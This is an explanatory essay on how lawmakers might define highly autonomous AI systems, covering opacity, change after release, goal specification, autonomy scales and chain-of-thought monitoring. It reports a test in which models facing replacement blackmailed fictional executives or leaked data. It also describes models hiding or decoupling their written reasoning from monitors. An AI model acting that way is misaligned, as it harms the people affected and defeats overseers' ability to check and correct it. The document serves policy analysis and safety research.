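# How to define a regulatory category of highly autonomous AI systems: opacity, change after deployment and goal specification

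## What are a regulatory category, an autonomous AI system and the three proposed features?

Highly autonomous AI systems carry out long tasks with little or no human approval. Some write and release software, some answer customers and pay refunds, and some check invoices and trigger the payments. Most of the law that applies to them was written for products that don't change after they leave the factory and for people who can answer for what they did. Lawmakers have to decide whether these systems need a legal class of their own. One proposal would define the class by three features: nobody can readily explain the system's decisions (opacity), its behaviour changes after release (mutability), and the people who use it cannot fully state in advance what it should achieve (the difficulty of goal specification). No statute appears to use exactly these three, although they overlap with several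 earlier lists of what makes AI hard to govern.

### What a legal category does

A regulatory category is a legally defined class with duties, permissions or liability rules that do not apply outside it. The same substance can face different rules depending on how a country classifies it. In the United Kingdom, melatonin, a hormone that people take to help them sleep, counts as a medicine, so a company generally needs a licence to sell it and a patient needs a prescription. In the United States, it counts as a dietary supplement, so supermarkets stock it and the maker does not have to prove to a regulator beforehand that it works.

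AI law works the same way. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers computer systems only if they meet its definition of an "AI system". A separate chapter, with its own definition, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. A definition is over-inclusive when it includes cases the rule has no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases the rule should cover. Most legal definitions are a little of both, and courts are used to applying them.

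Definitions also become outdated. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which restricted "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As chips got faster, officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries. The government had used speed as a proxy for what it cared about, and the proxy became less accurate over time. The same could happen to any feature that lawmakers choose as a proxy for risky autonomy.

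### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained mathematical core, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. An AI system is the model together with the software, instructions, tools and interface through which it acts. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that affect the outside world. The difference between a model and a system matters legally when one company builds an agent on another company's model. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act can then regulate both the model and the system around it, with separate duties for the supplier of each.

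The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over long periods, and treats a single AI agent as something simpler. Many other writers use the terms interchangeably, so a statute that relied on either term would have to define it.

Autonomy is the extent to which a system decides and acts without a person approving or directing each step. It differs from automation, in which a person settles in advance everything the system does. For example, a hospital's stock program might contain the rule "when fewer than 500 boxes of gloves remain, order 1,000 from the usual supplier". The program places orders with nobody watching, but it is only automated, because it follows a rule that someone wrote. The hospital could instead give an agent access to stock records, supplier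 catalogues and a payment account, and tell it to keep the wards supplied within a monthly budget. The agent would work out what to buy, from whom and when, and then pay. According to Nannini and colleagues, the common types of agent now in use include ones that check invoices against purchase orders and trigger payment.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also distinguish goal autonomy, which is choosing a goal, from solution autonomy, which is choosing how to reach a goal someone else has set. On their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, and the agent has solution autonomy. Nannini and colleagues likewise place a system that changes its own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction".

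The line is probably less clean than that. A purchasing agent that concludes it needs a second glove supplier has given itself a sub-goal, and a law based on goal autonomy would have to define when a sub-goal becomes a goal. Some experimental evidence also suggests that people can set a system's goals and still lose control of them. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law-reform body for England and Wales, describes a test in which an AI developer gave 16 models simple business tasks and e-mail access inside a fictitious company. The models then received information that the company would replace them, or that its objectives had changed and now conflicted with their assigned goals. Although people had set all the original goals, some of the models blackmailed fictional executives or leaked sensitive information to fictional competitors, even when expressly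 instructed not to.

### Who stands behind the system

An agent usually involves at least three parties. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds it into a product (here, purchasing software for hospitals), and the operator uses the product (here, the hospital). Reed and colleagues call the integrator the "deployer" and the operator the "user", but in the AI Act the "deployer" is the operator. The Act's "provider" can be the developer or the integrator, depending on whether the provider supplies a model or a finished system.

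Each party knows something the others do not. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and some of the ways they fail, but not what customers will use them for. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm would occur, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Operators understand their own use best but may never hear about weaknesses found upstream. Sometimes commercial confidentiality keeps that information from them. In other cases nobody upstream knew either, or the risk arises only from how the parts interact and cannot be seen until the hospital starts placing orders.

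Control is just as scattered. The hospital can switch the agent off but had little say in its design. A firm that prepared training data may have shaped the agent's behaviour a good deal and have no contact with the hospital. Real chains can include more than three parties. The Law Commission describes a medical diagnostics system that involves a healthcare provider, its main contractor, the developer of the underlying model, a data-preparation firm and a separate software company, none of them chosen by the patient. A rule that presupposes one party with full knowledge and full control will often have no one to apply to. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated operator primarily responsible, but would also consider what each of the others contributed, knew and could have prevented.

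### The definition already in force

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a leading definition of an AI system, and the AI Act uses a similar one. Both cover a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce an output, for example a forecast, a piece of text, a suggestion or a decision, that can affect the physical or digital world. Three phrases in the Act's version are relevant to the proposed category: the system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and works "for explicit or implicit objectives".

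Early definitions treated autonomy as independence from human supervision. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), the OECD's 2019 text made autonomy a matter of degree, and the later idea of adaptiveness added the possibility that a system's behaviour could change in use after release.

All three phrases are very broad. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which do not bind the courts, count a system as autonomous even if a person has to type in every input, as long as it generates the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it. Adaptiveness is optional, because the Act's definition says only that a system "may" show it. Objectives can be explicit, such as a cost function that the developer encodes, or implicit, meaning that they have to be deduced from the system's behaviour or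 underlying assumptions. The guidelines exclude programs that only execute rules written entirely by people, along with some simple statistical methods. The Act's definition therefore covers the purchasing agent and an e-mail spam filter that learned from labelled examples, but not the hospital's 500-box rule.

The definition partly matches two of the three proposed features and does not mention the third, opacity. Adaptiveness comes closest to mutability, but the Act's explanatory text ties adaptiveness to self-learning, and a system can change without learning, for instance when the developer replaces the model. The phrase about objectives allows for goals that nobody has written down, but the definition does not use the difficulty of writing them down as a criterion.

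Commentators disagree about whether the existing wording works for agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that "varying levels of autonomy" suited tools that took one input and gave one output, where the only real variable was how much a human reviewed the result, but fails for systems that run through many steps in a live environment. It makes a similar complaint about the Act's "intended purpose" (the use for which the provider intends the system), because the term assumes a fixed use against which someone can check compliance. Nannini and colleagues reply, in effect, that the definition is deliberately broad, that an agent satisfies every element of it, and that legislators left out the word "agent" so that they would not have to rewrite the law for each new design.

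Nannini and colleagues make the stronger case that the Act covers agents, but it also covers nearly all other modern AI. Its heavier duties depend largely on what a system is for. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk. On Nannini and colleagues' mapping, an agent that handles invoices and payments does not, unless it also assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act would therefore probably impose few duties on the hospital's purchasing agent, however much freedom it had. A category based on autonomy would aim to fill this gap.

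Borrowing an existing definition of "agent" would not settle how to define the category either. An OECD paper of February 2026 compared 18 sources. According to PPC Land's trade-press account, *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 referred to objectives and outputs, most definitions included autonomy, and adaptiveness was common but not universal. Many systems that experts would call agents need not change after deployment.

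### The three features, in one hospital

**Opacity** is the inability of a given person, such as a developer, regulator or court, to find out why a system produced an output. Suppose a ward runs short of gloves after the purchasing agent drops a long-standing supplier, and the hospital wants to know why the agent did so. The Law Commission identifies two obstacles. The first is that companies keep the technical details of their systems secret. The second is that a modern model is a mathematical function so large that even its designers, with every detail available, may be unable to trace an output to a reason. A court order might overcome the first obstacle but not the second. Asking the agent is unreliable, because its explanation may sound plausible but have no connection with what produced the decision.

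**Mutability** is change in a system's behaviour after release, whether through new weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), memory, instructions, tools or surroundings. Suppose the hospital tests the agent in March and is satisfied. By June, the developer has updated the model, the integrator has connected two more catalogues, and the agent has accumulated notes on which suppliers deliver late. The agent now buys differently, although the contract and product name are the same and each change may have seemed unimportant to the person who made it.

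**Goal specification** means stating what a system should achieve, and within what limits, completely enough that pursuing the statement gives the intended result. An agent told to "keep the wards supplied at the lowest cost" could comply by buying gloves that tear easily, latex gloves for a ward where a nurse is allergic to latex, or dressings that expire next week. The hospital can write a rule against each of these purchases, but someone has to think of it first, and an experienced human buyer would not need the rule. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), an early law-review article on the subject, quotes a more drastic textbook example, in which a system told to minimise human suffering might find that the surest method is to have no humans. The hospital's problem is less dramatic and much more likely. It also requires no goal autonomy, since the hospital chose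 the aim and the problem came from how the agent pursued it.

### How the trio compares with earlier lists

Lawyers have been listing the legally difficult features of AI for at least a decade. Scherer and the Law Commission have done so, as has the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The taskforce's Legal Statement on liability for AI harms, published on 7 July 2026, defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement names three characteristics that create legal uncertainty: an unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, opaque reasoning, and limited user control over outputs.

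| List | Opacity | Mutability | Goal specification | What else it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scherer | Yes, mainly as secrecy | Under foreseeability, as learning after release | Under control, as objectives that diverge from human interests | Autonomy; development work that is hard to see, scattered and piecemeal |
| Law Commission | Yes, as secrecy and as complexity | Yes, as adaptiveness | In passing, as a risk of adaptive systems | Autonomy; human reliance on AI; training data |
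| UK Jurisdiction Taskforce | Yes, of the reasoning process | Not separately | Not separately | Autonomy, as the definition itself; unpredictability; limited user control |

Opacity is the only feature listed separately on all three lists, and its meaning differs between them. Scherer mostly meant proprietary code that outsiders could not inspect or reverse-engineer. He contrasted AI with the car, which has about 30,000 parts whose interactions designers, parts makers and mechanics all understand. The Taskforce means that the system's own reasoning is opaque. If a statute used only the word "opaque", a court would have to choose between these meanings, which call for different remedies.

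Scherer also considers how people build AI. Developers need little visible infrastructure, they can be far apart, and they can assemble a system from components that other people designed for other purposes. A regulator might therefore not find the system at all, and the three proposed features include nothing similar to these characteristics. Scherer expected large, visible companies to lead development, which would make at least the most advanced systems easier to find.

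Scherer also objected to defining AI as machines that pursue goals, as some writers do, and his objection bears on the third feature. He thought the definition unhelpful for regulation because it replaces one hard word, "intelligence", with another, "goal". If a goal is any end that someone can state specifically, a simple stamping machine has one. If a goal requires intention, a court has to decide whether a machine can intend anything. A definition based on the *difficulty* of stating a goal might avoid this problem, because the difficulty lies with the people stating it. But it would have to specify how difficult the goal must be to state, and for whom.

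The Law Commission adds people's reliance on the system. As a system improves, the person supervising it tends to assume it is right and stops checking. In the hospital, the purchasing manager would approve every order without reading it. The agent would then have no human direction in practice, even though a person formally directs each step.

Unpredictability and lack of control, which the Taskforce lists, are effects, and the three proposed features (opacity, mutability and incomplete goals) are among their possible causes. Listing effects suits a document about non-deliberate harm under English private law, where a court looks back and asks what someone could have foreseen. Causes are more useful to a regulator that wants to act before any harm occurs, because it can require records of decisions or fresh tests after an update but cannot practically order a system to be predictable. The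 Taskforce did not argue for a new category. It concluded that existing English law can deal with most AI harms, so its list is weak support for separate rules.

The Taskforce put autonomy first, as did Scherer and the Law Commission. The January 2026 draft of the Statement explained autonomy as the ability to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. That test is nearly as broad as the AI Act's. The three proposed features, by contrast, don't include autonomy. A spam filter that retrains itself every night has all three. Its owner may be unable to explain why it blocked a given message, its behaviour changes from week to week, and nobody has written down completely what counts as spam. Yet the worst it can do on its own is misfile email. Unless the definition also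 sets a minimum level of autonomy, the category will include the spam filter as well as the purchasing agent.

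## How much independence makes a system "highly" autonomous, and can it be measured?

A minimum level of autonomy would keep the spam filter out of the category, but lawmakers would first have to decide what to measure. People who call a system autonomous may mean that it acts without anyone's approval, works unattended for a long time, has wide permissions, takes actions nobody can undo, or sets its own goals.

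How long a system works unattended, what it is allowed to do and whether its mistakes can be undone can vary separately. A research agent might read medical journals unattended for nine hours but have no ability to spend money, while a hospital's purchasing agent might finish an order in two minutes. If the purchasing agent orders the wrong gloves, the hospital can probably return them, but it may not be able to recover money the agent pays to a fraudulent supplier, even though the agent had the same independence in both cases.

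*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates permissions from autonomy. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and "agency" as the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A regulator would presumably care little about the calculator agent, so a threshold based on autonomy in this narrow sense would still be over-inclusive.

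### Goal autonomy and solution autonomy

The line probably shouldn't be drawn between choosing a goal (goal autonomy) and choosing how to reach it (solution autonomy). Reed and colleagues trace the unpredictability of agents to solution autonomy. The agent picks its own means, changes them as new information comes in, can recruit other AI systems as assistants, and deals directly with outside systems to make payments. The purchasing agent could do all of that, and empty the hospital's account, while pursuing the goal the hospital gave it.

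People also disagree about which systems have goal autonomy. Reed and colleagues reserve it for human users, but Google Cloud and a 2025 European Commission report, both quoted in *Mind The Gap*, describe agentic AI as able to "set goals". A statute that made goal autonomy the threshold might therefore cover every agent on the market or none of them, depending on which view it followed.

A graded measure handles sub-goals better. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, includes a scale of "volition" that Chiappetta and Mahari proposed the same year. A system that scores 0 acts only when someone prompts it. At 1 it fills small gaps, at 2 it starts simple subplans, at 3 it launches multi-step plans or uses tools on its own initiative, and at 4 it sustains self-directed activity across different contexts. A purchasing agent that decides to look for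 a second glove supplier would score 2 or 3. Only a score of 4 comes close to what Reed and colleagues mean by goal autonomy.

Reed and colleagues also define full autonomy as the AI's ability to make decisions and put them into effect without human approval. Even the spam filter meets this definition whenever it moves a message to the junk folder.

### The driving analogy

The best-known scale of autonomy is for cars, where SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when it signals. At Level 4 it needs no human backup in those conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive anywhere a human driver could. The levels mostly depend on who watches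 the road and who takes over when something goes wrong.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a simpler, pass-or-fail test for self-driving. To pass, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, presents British law as a system of levels, but a vehicle's SAE level has no legal effect, even though the test corresponds roughly to SAE Level 3 and above.

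The Act distinguishes two ways of operating. According to Interface, a "user-in-charge" may sit in the driver's seat while the car drives itself, and remains responsible for things like insurance and seatbelts but not for speeding. In the "no-user-in-charge" mode, nobody on board supervises.

This works for cars for two reasons that don't apply to agents. First, driving is one activity, so a regulator can compare the car with a careful human driver, whereas the same agent might buy gloves and draft contracts. Second, the authorities assess a vehicle before it can operate as self-driving, in what Reed and colleagues call "effectively a driving test". Interface acknowledges that agents have no such authorisation scheme, and that in 2025 there was little evidence about how well the Act worked because self-driving vehicles were not yet in use on British roads.

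### Levels for AI agents

Interface's brief grew out of a 2024 workshop paper of the same name, in which Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed an "autonomy scale" for agents. Its five levels are based on how broad the agent's functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and how much access it has to outside tools and environments. Agents at Levels 1 and 2 perform narrow tasks under substantial oversight. An agent at Level 5 pursues open-ended goals in an open environment with minimal human intervention.

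Combining breadth, control and access in one number works poorly when a system ranks high on some and low on others. An agent that only buys gloves, but decides for itself when and how to buy them and searches the whole web for suppliers, ranks near the bottom for breadth and near the top for control and access. The brief is also inconsistent about Level 3. According to its summary, responsibility starts to move from users to developers at Levels 3 and 4, but its main text groups Level 3 with the levels at which the user is in charge. This inconsistency matters because the scale is meant to help courts allocate liability.

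Lassiter and Bent collect four more schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE levels, Morris and colleagues (2023) graded the AI's role, Feng and colleagues graded the role left to the user, and the OECD graded how far a system can act before a person has a say.

| Scheme | What changes up the scale | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks the system performs alone | One automated task, with direct oversight of the rest | All tasks, with no oversight or control |
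| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | Tool | Fully autonomous agent |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Operator | Observer |
| OECD | What the system can do without a person | Recommend only | Act with no human involvement |

The labels are easy to confuse. "Consultant" is Level 2 on Morris and colleagues' scale, where the AI gives advice when a person asks for it, and Level 3 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the user gives advice and the agent does the work. A contract or statute that required "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either.

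Feng and colleagues give the most detailed scale, which has five levels. At Level 1 the user plans the work and the agent helps on request. At Level 2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time. At Level 3 the agent leads but consults the user about preferences and direction. At Level 4 it contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, for instance when it needs a password or sign-off for a consequential action. At Level 5 the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

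The OECD's scale has four levels. With no-action autonomy, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. With low-action autonomy, it acts only if a person approves. With medium-action autonomy, it acts unless a person stops it, and with high-action autonomy it acts entirely on its own.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the most widely cited measurements. Its method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a human t minutes, the estimated chance that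 the agent succeeds is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(b ln t − a)),

where a and b are numbers that METR fits separately for each agent. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which p equals one half, which is t = e^(a/b). For GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. That doesn't mean GPT-5 had an even chance on each two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

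By 2026 the tests had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR's January suite of 228 tasks contained only 31 that took people eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, published on 20 November, uses a suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

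A doubling every 3.6 months is about a tenfold increase each year, so a legal threshold in hours would go out of date much faster than the American export limit on computer speed did. The same multiple of time can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours.

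The bigger problem is that a time horizon measures capability rather than independence. METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long horizon also doesn't mean that an employer could leave the agent alone. METR's November tests included work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, using tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

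### How long do agents actually run, and how often do people stop them?

Records of real use come closer to what a regulator would want to know. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reproduced by The Greek Courier, examined how people use the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It measured the length of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026 (elsewhere the study gives about 42).

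These figures are far shorter than METR's estimate at the time, which gave a leading model a horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly. METR tests what a model can do with no human interaction and no real consequences, and it measures tasks by how long they take people. Claude Code pauses to ask questions, and its users interrupt it. Anthropic still concludes that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. That seems plausible, although Anthropic sells the product and benefits if people trust it more.

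The study's most useful finding for lawmakers is that experienced users let Claude Code act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had completed 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. The interruption rate was about 9% for the experienced users, compared with 5% for people at around ten sessions. Experienced users had apparently stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble instead. A regulator who measured autonomy by counting approvals would therefore conclude that Claude Code was more autonomous with experienced users, but would conclude the opposite by counting interruptions.

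Both counts come from one company's coding tool, and the latest figures date from January. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. All of those sessions were interactive, so they presumably provide little evidence about agents that run on a schedule with no user present, which are the most relevant to a law on high autonomy.

Feng and colleagues propose testing autonomy directly. An evaluator would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, and rate it Level 5 if it reached a chosen success rate. If it fell short, a standby user would offer approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until it passed, and the amount of help it needed would determine its level. The test might work for an agent with built-in approval steps, which would stall until someone approved. But if the hospital's purchasing agent bought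 the wrong gloves half the time, it would fail the unassisted round and get a reassuringly low autonomy rating, even though nobody at the hospital was checking its orders.

### Are levels the wrong idea?

*Mind The Gap* rejects levels. On its account, ordinary program code around a language model turns it into an agent. The code prompts the model, reads its output as a command to other software, executes the command, feeds the result back and repeats the cycle until it meets a stopping condition. A system either has this loop or doesn't. A state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a great deal if it runs in such a loop with permission to alter a live database.

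*Mind The Gap* argues that if regulators put both on one scale according to how much people supervise them, they miss the engineering decisions that create the risk, such as which functions the agent can call and whether it runs in an isolated environment. They may also exempt the wrong systems. If the law reserved the word "agentic" for Levels 4 and 5, developers of Level 3 agents would have a safe harbour, even though those agents already plan and carry out multi-step actions.

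The objection is right about where agents begin. A test for the loop and its tools would exclude the spam filter, which the AI Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" does not exclude. The objection is much less convincing about the differences among agents, because the amount of human control can vary while the equipment stays the same. Feng and colleagues give one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI at all five levels. At Level 2 the user edits the plan and does the data analysis, while at Level 5 the user gets a finished report.

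*Mind The Gap* also weakens its own case when it describes autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a function call. A developer can require confirmation for every call, for payments above £500, or for none, so autonomy in this sense varies widely by degree. A sensible law could use the loop and its tools to decide whether a system is an agent, and a scale to decide how independent it is.

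### One model in three products

Suppose the hospital can buy the same model in three forms. The first is a chatbot without tools, which suggests suppliers, and a member of staff places the order. The second is an agent that finds suppliers, compares prices and prepares orders, but needs the purchasing manager's approval for each purchase. The third has a monthly budget and needs no approvals, though the manager can read its log and switch it off.

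| Product | Feng and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Level 1 of 5: user as operator | No-action autonomy, lowest of 4 |
| Agent with approval for each purchase | Level 4 of 5: user as approver | Low-action autonomy, second-lowest of 4 |
| Agent with a monthly budget | Level 5 of 5: user as observer | Medium- or high-action autonomy, the top two of 4 |

The scales agree about the chatbot but disagree about the agent that needs approval. Feng and colleagues place it near the top because it does all the planning and needs the manager only for approval. The OECD's scale places it near the bottom because no money moves until the manager agrees. If a statute defined "highly autonomous" as the top two levels, it would cover both agents under Feng and colleagues' scale but only the budget agent under the OECD's.

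Small differences in human involvement change the ratings. If the manager chose the suppliers and quantities, and the agent only proposed each order, Feng and colleagues would rate it Level 1, although the manager would still approve every purchase. If the budget agent messaged the manager whenever a supplier rejected its payment, it would drop to Level 4, the same level as the agent that can't buy anything without permission. On the OECD's scale, the budget agent has medium autonomy if someone can stop it before it pays, and high autonomy if the manager only reads the log at the end of the month.

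Measuring autonomy by counting interventions can give very different results for the same system, depending on the formula. Lassiter and Bent list two versions of the measure, and both treat a manual approval as an intervention. The first is the share of tasks in which a supervisor intervenes, and the second is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps. If the approval agent takes 40 steps to prepare each order and the manager approves it once, the first version gives 100% and the second gives 2.5%. METR's time horizon can't distinguish the products, because a regulator who tested the model once would assign the same number to all three.

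For a lawmaker worried about unsupervised spending, the OECD's scale is probably the better guide, because its rating changes when a system can spend money without anyone's approval. But it gives the same rating to an agent with £200 a month and one with £2 million a month, and to purchases that the hospital can return and payments that it can't recover. A definition of "highly autonomous" would need to state separately which actions a system can take without approval, and how much damage those actions could do before someone could reverse them. An inspector could check the first from the system's settings, provided the approvals are more than a formality. The second needs a limit on money or harm, which none of these scales provides.

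## What is opacity, and which safety assumptions does it break?

An inspector can read an agent's settings to see which payments it may make without approval. It is much harder to find out why the agent made a particular payment, and the remedy depends on what is stopping the inspector from finding out.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by the observer's lack of technical skill, and by the nature and scale of machine learning. Disclosure can end secrecy, but it helps unskilled observers only if they can also get expert help. It does not make a large learned model intelligible, because the developer may have nothing left to disclose.

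The Law Commission's example of secrecy is *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case in which a court sentenced a man partly on the basis of COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its method was a trade secret. He argued that using COMPAS violated his right to due process, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the program relied on public data and his own answers, and its score was not the only factor in the sentence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that forced disclosure would restore oversight here. COMPAS is a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess, and it predicts reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers.

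Opacity from lack of expertise can affect even competent experts. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that an expert may face too many connections to examine, or may still be reviewing a model when its developer replaces it. They call this opacity "in practice". A system is opaque "in principle" when nobody can understand it, including its developer. They consider virtually every system that learned from a large dataset opaque in both senses. "In principle" is probably too strong, since they include cases where scientists merely don't know the underlying mathematics yet, but a regulator has to work with the methods that exist now.

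### Why the weights do not contain reasons

Suppose a court orders the developer to hand over the model behind the hospital's purchasing agent. The court receives a file of perhaps hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights. When the agent reads a supplier's record, software converts the text into numbers and combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition. It then calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, and repeats the process. An expert can inspect every multiplication in this process.

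No single weight stands for "late deliveries" or "price". Training adjusted the weights together until the model's outputs improved, and each weight can contribute to a vast number of unrelated outputs. The expert could list all the arithmetic that led to the word "cancel" and still not know whether the agent dropped the supplier for delivering late or for being last in the catalogue.

### Written reasoning is an unreliable substitute

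Many current models write out their working before they answer. This "chain of thought" is in ordinary language, so it looks like the explanation that the weights don't provide. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways it can mislead. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. Writing may give the model extra computation that it needs but that the words don't describe. Or the model may hide information in its choice and order of words.

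Researchers often test for after-the-fact justification by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an Anthropic study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in which the models' reasoning acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

The final answer can be even less informative than the reasoning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% of traces and 5.3% of answers. A hospital that saved only its agent's messages to staff might discard the more informative record. However, the acknowledgment rates depend on the scoring method. Two automated methods in the study produced overall faithfulness rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

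OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that the company published with the model, reports a more direct test of whether a model can separate its written reasoning from its answer. The test suite contains over 13,000 tasks. Each combines a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant words, write only in lowercase, or add a given word to every sentence. OpenAI reported results for three sets of exam-style questions and compared reasoning of similar length, because longer reasoning is harder to control. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or word fragments), the models followed the instruction at these rates:

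| Model | Share of traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, the models were asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. The two older models reasoned about the question anyway. Astra answered correctly, but its written reasoning was about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and contained nothing about how it reached the answer.

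Astra did this on instruction, so the experiment does not show that it hides its reasoning unprompted. But OpenAI also found a mismatch without that instruction. When OpenAI made a controlled change to a set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale.

More often, Astra wrote less. OpenAI attributes most of the decline in what a monitor can learn from Astra's reasoning to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so written reasoning is probably still useful on problems hard enough to require it. It may be least useful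 for routine work such as reordering gloves.

The trend isn't uniform. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon could control its reasoning no better than an earlier Gemini model after accounting for length, although the company also called Argon harder to monitor than past models. Outsiders have difficulty checking these findings because developers restrict access to raw reasoning. They do so because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman propose giving qualified third parties access, which would address the secrecy but not the mismatch.

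### What inspecting the internals can add

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning. One candidate is a probe, a small statistical model that learns to predict some fact about a larger model from the larger model's internal activity. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did as well as an AI monitor that read the full reasoning, and probes applied afterward did better.

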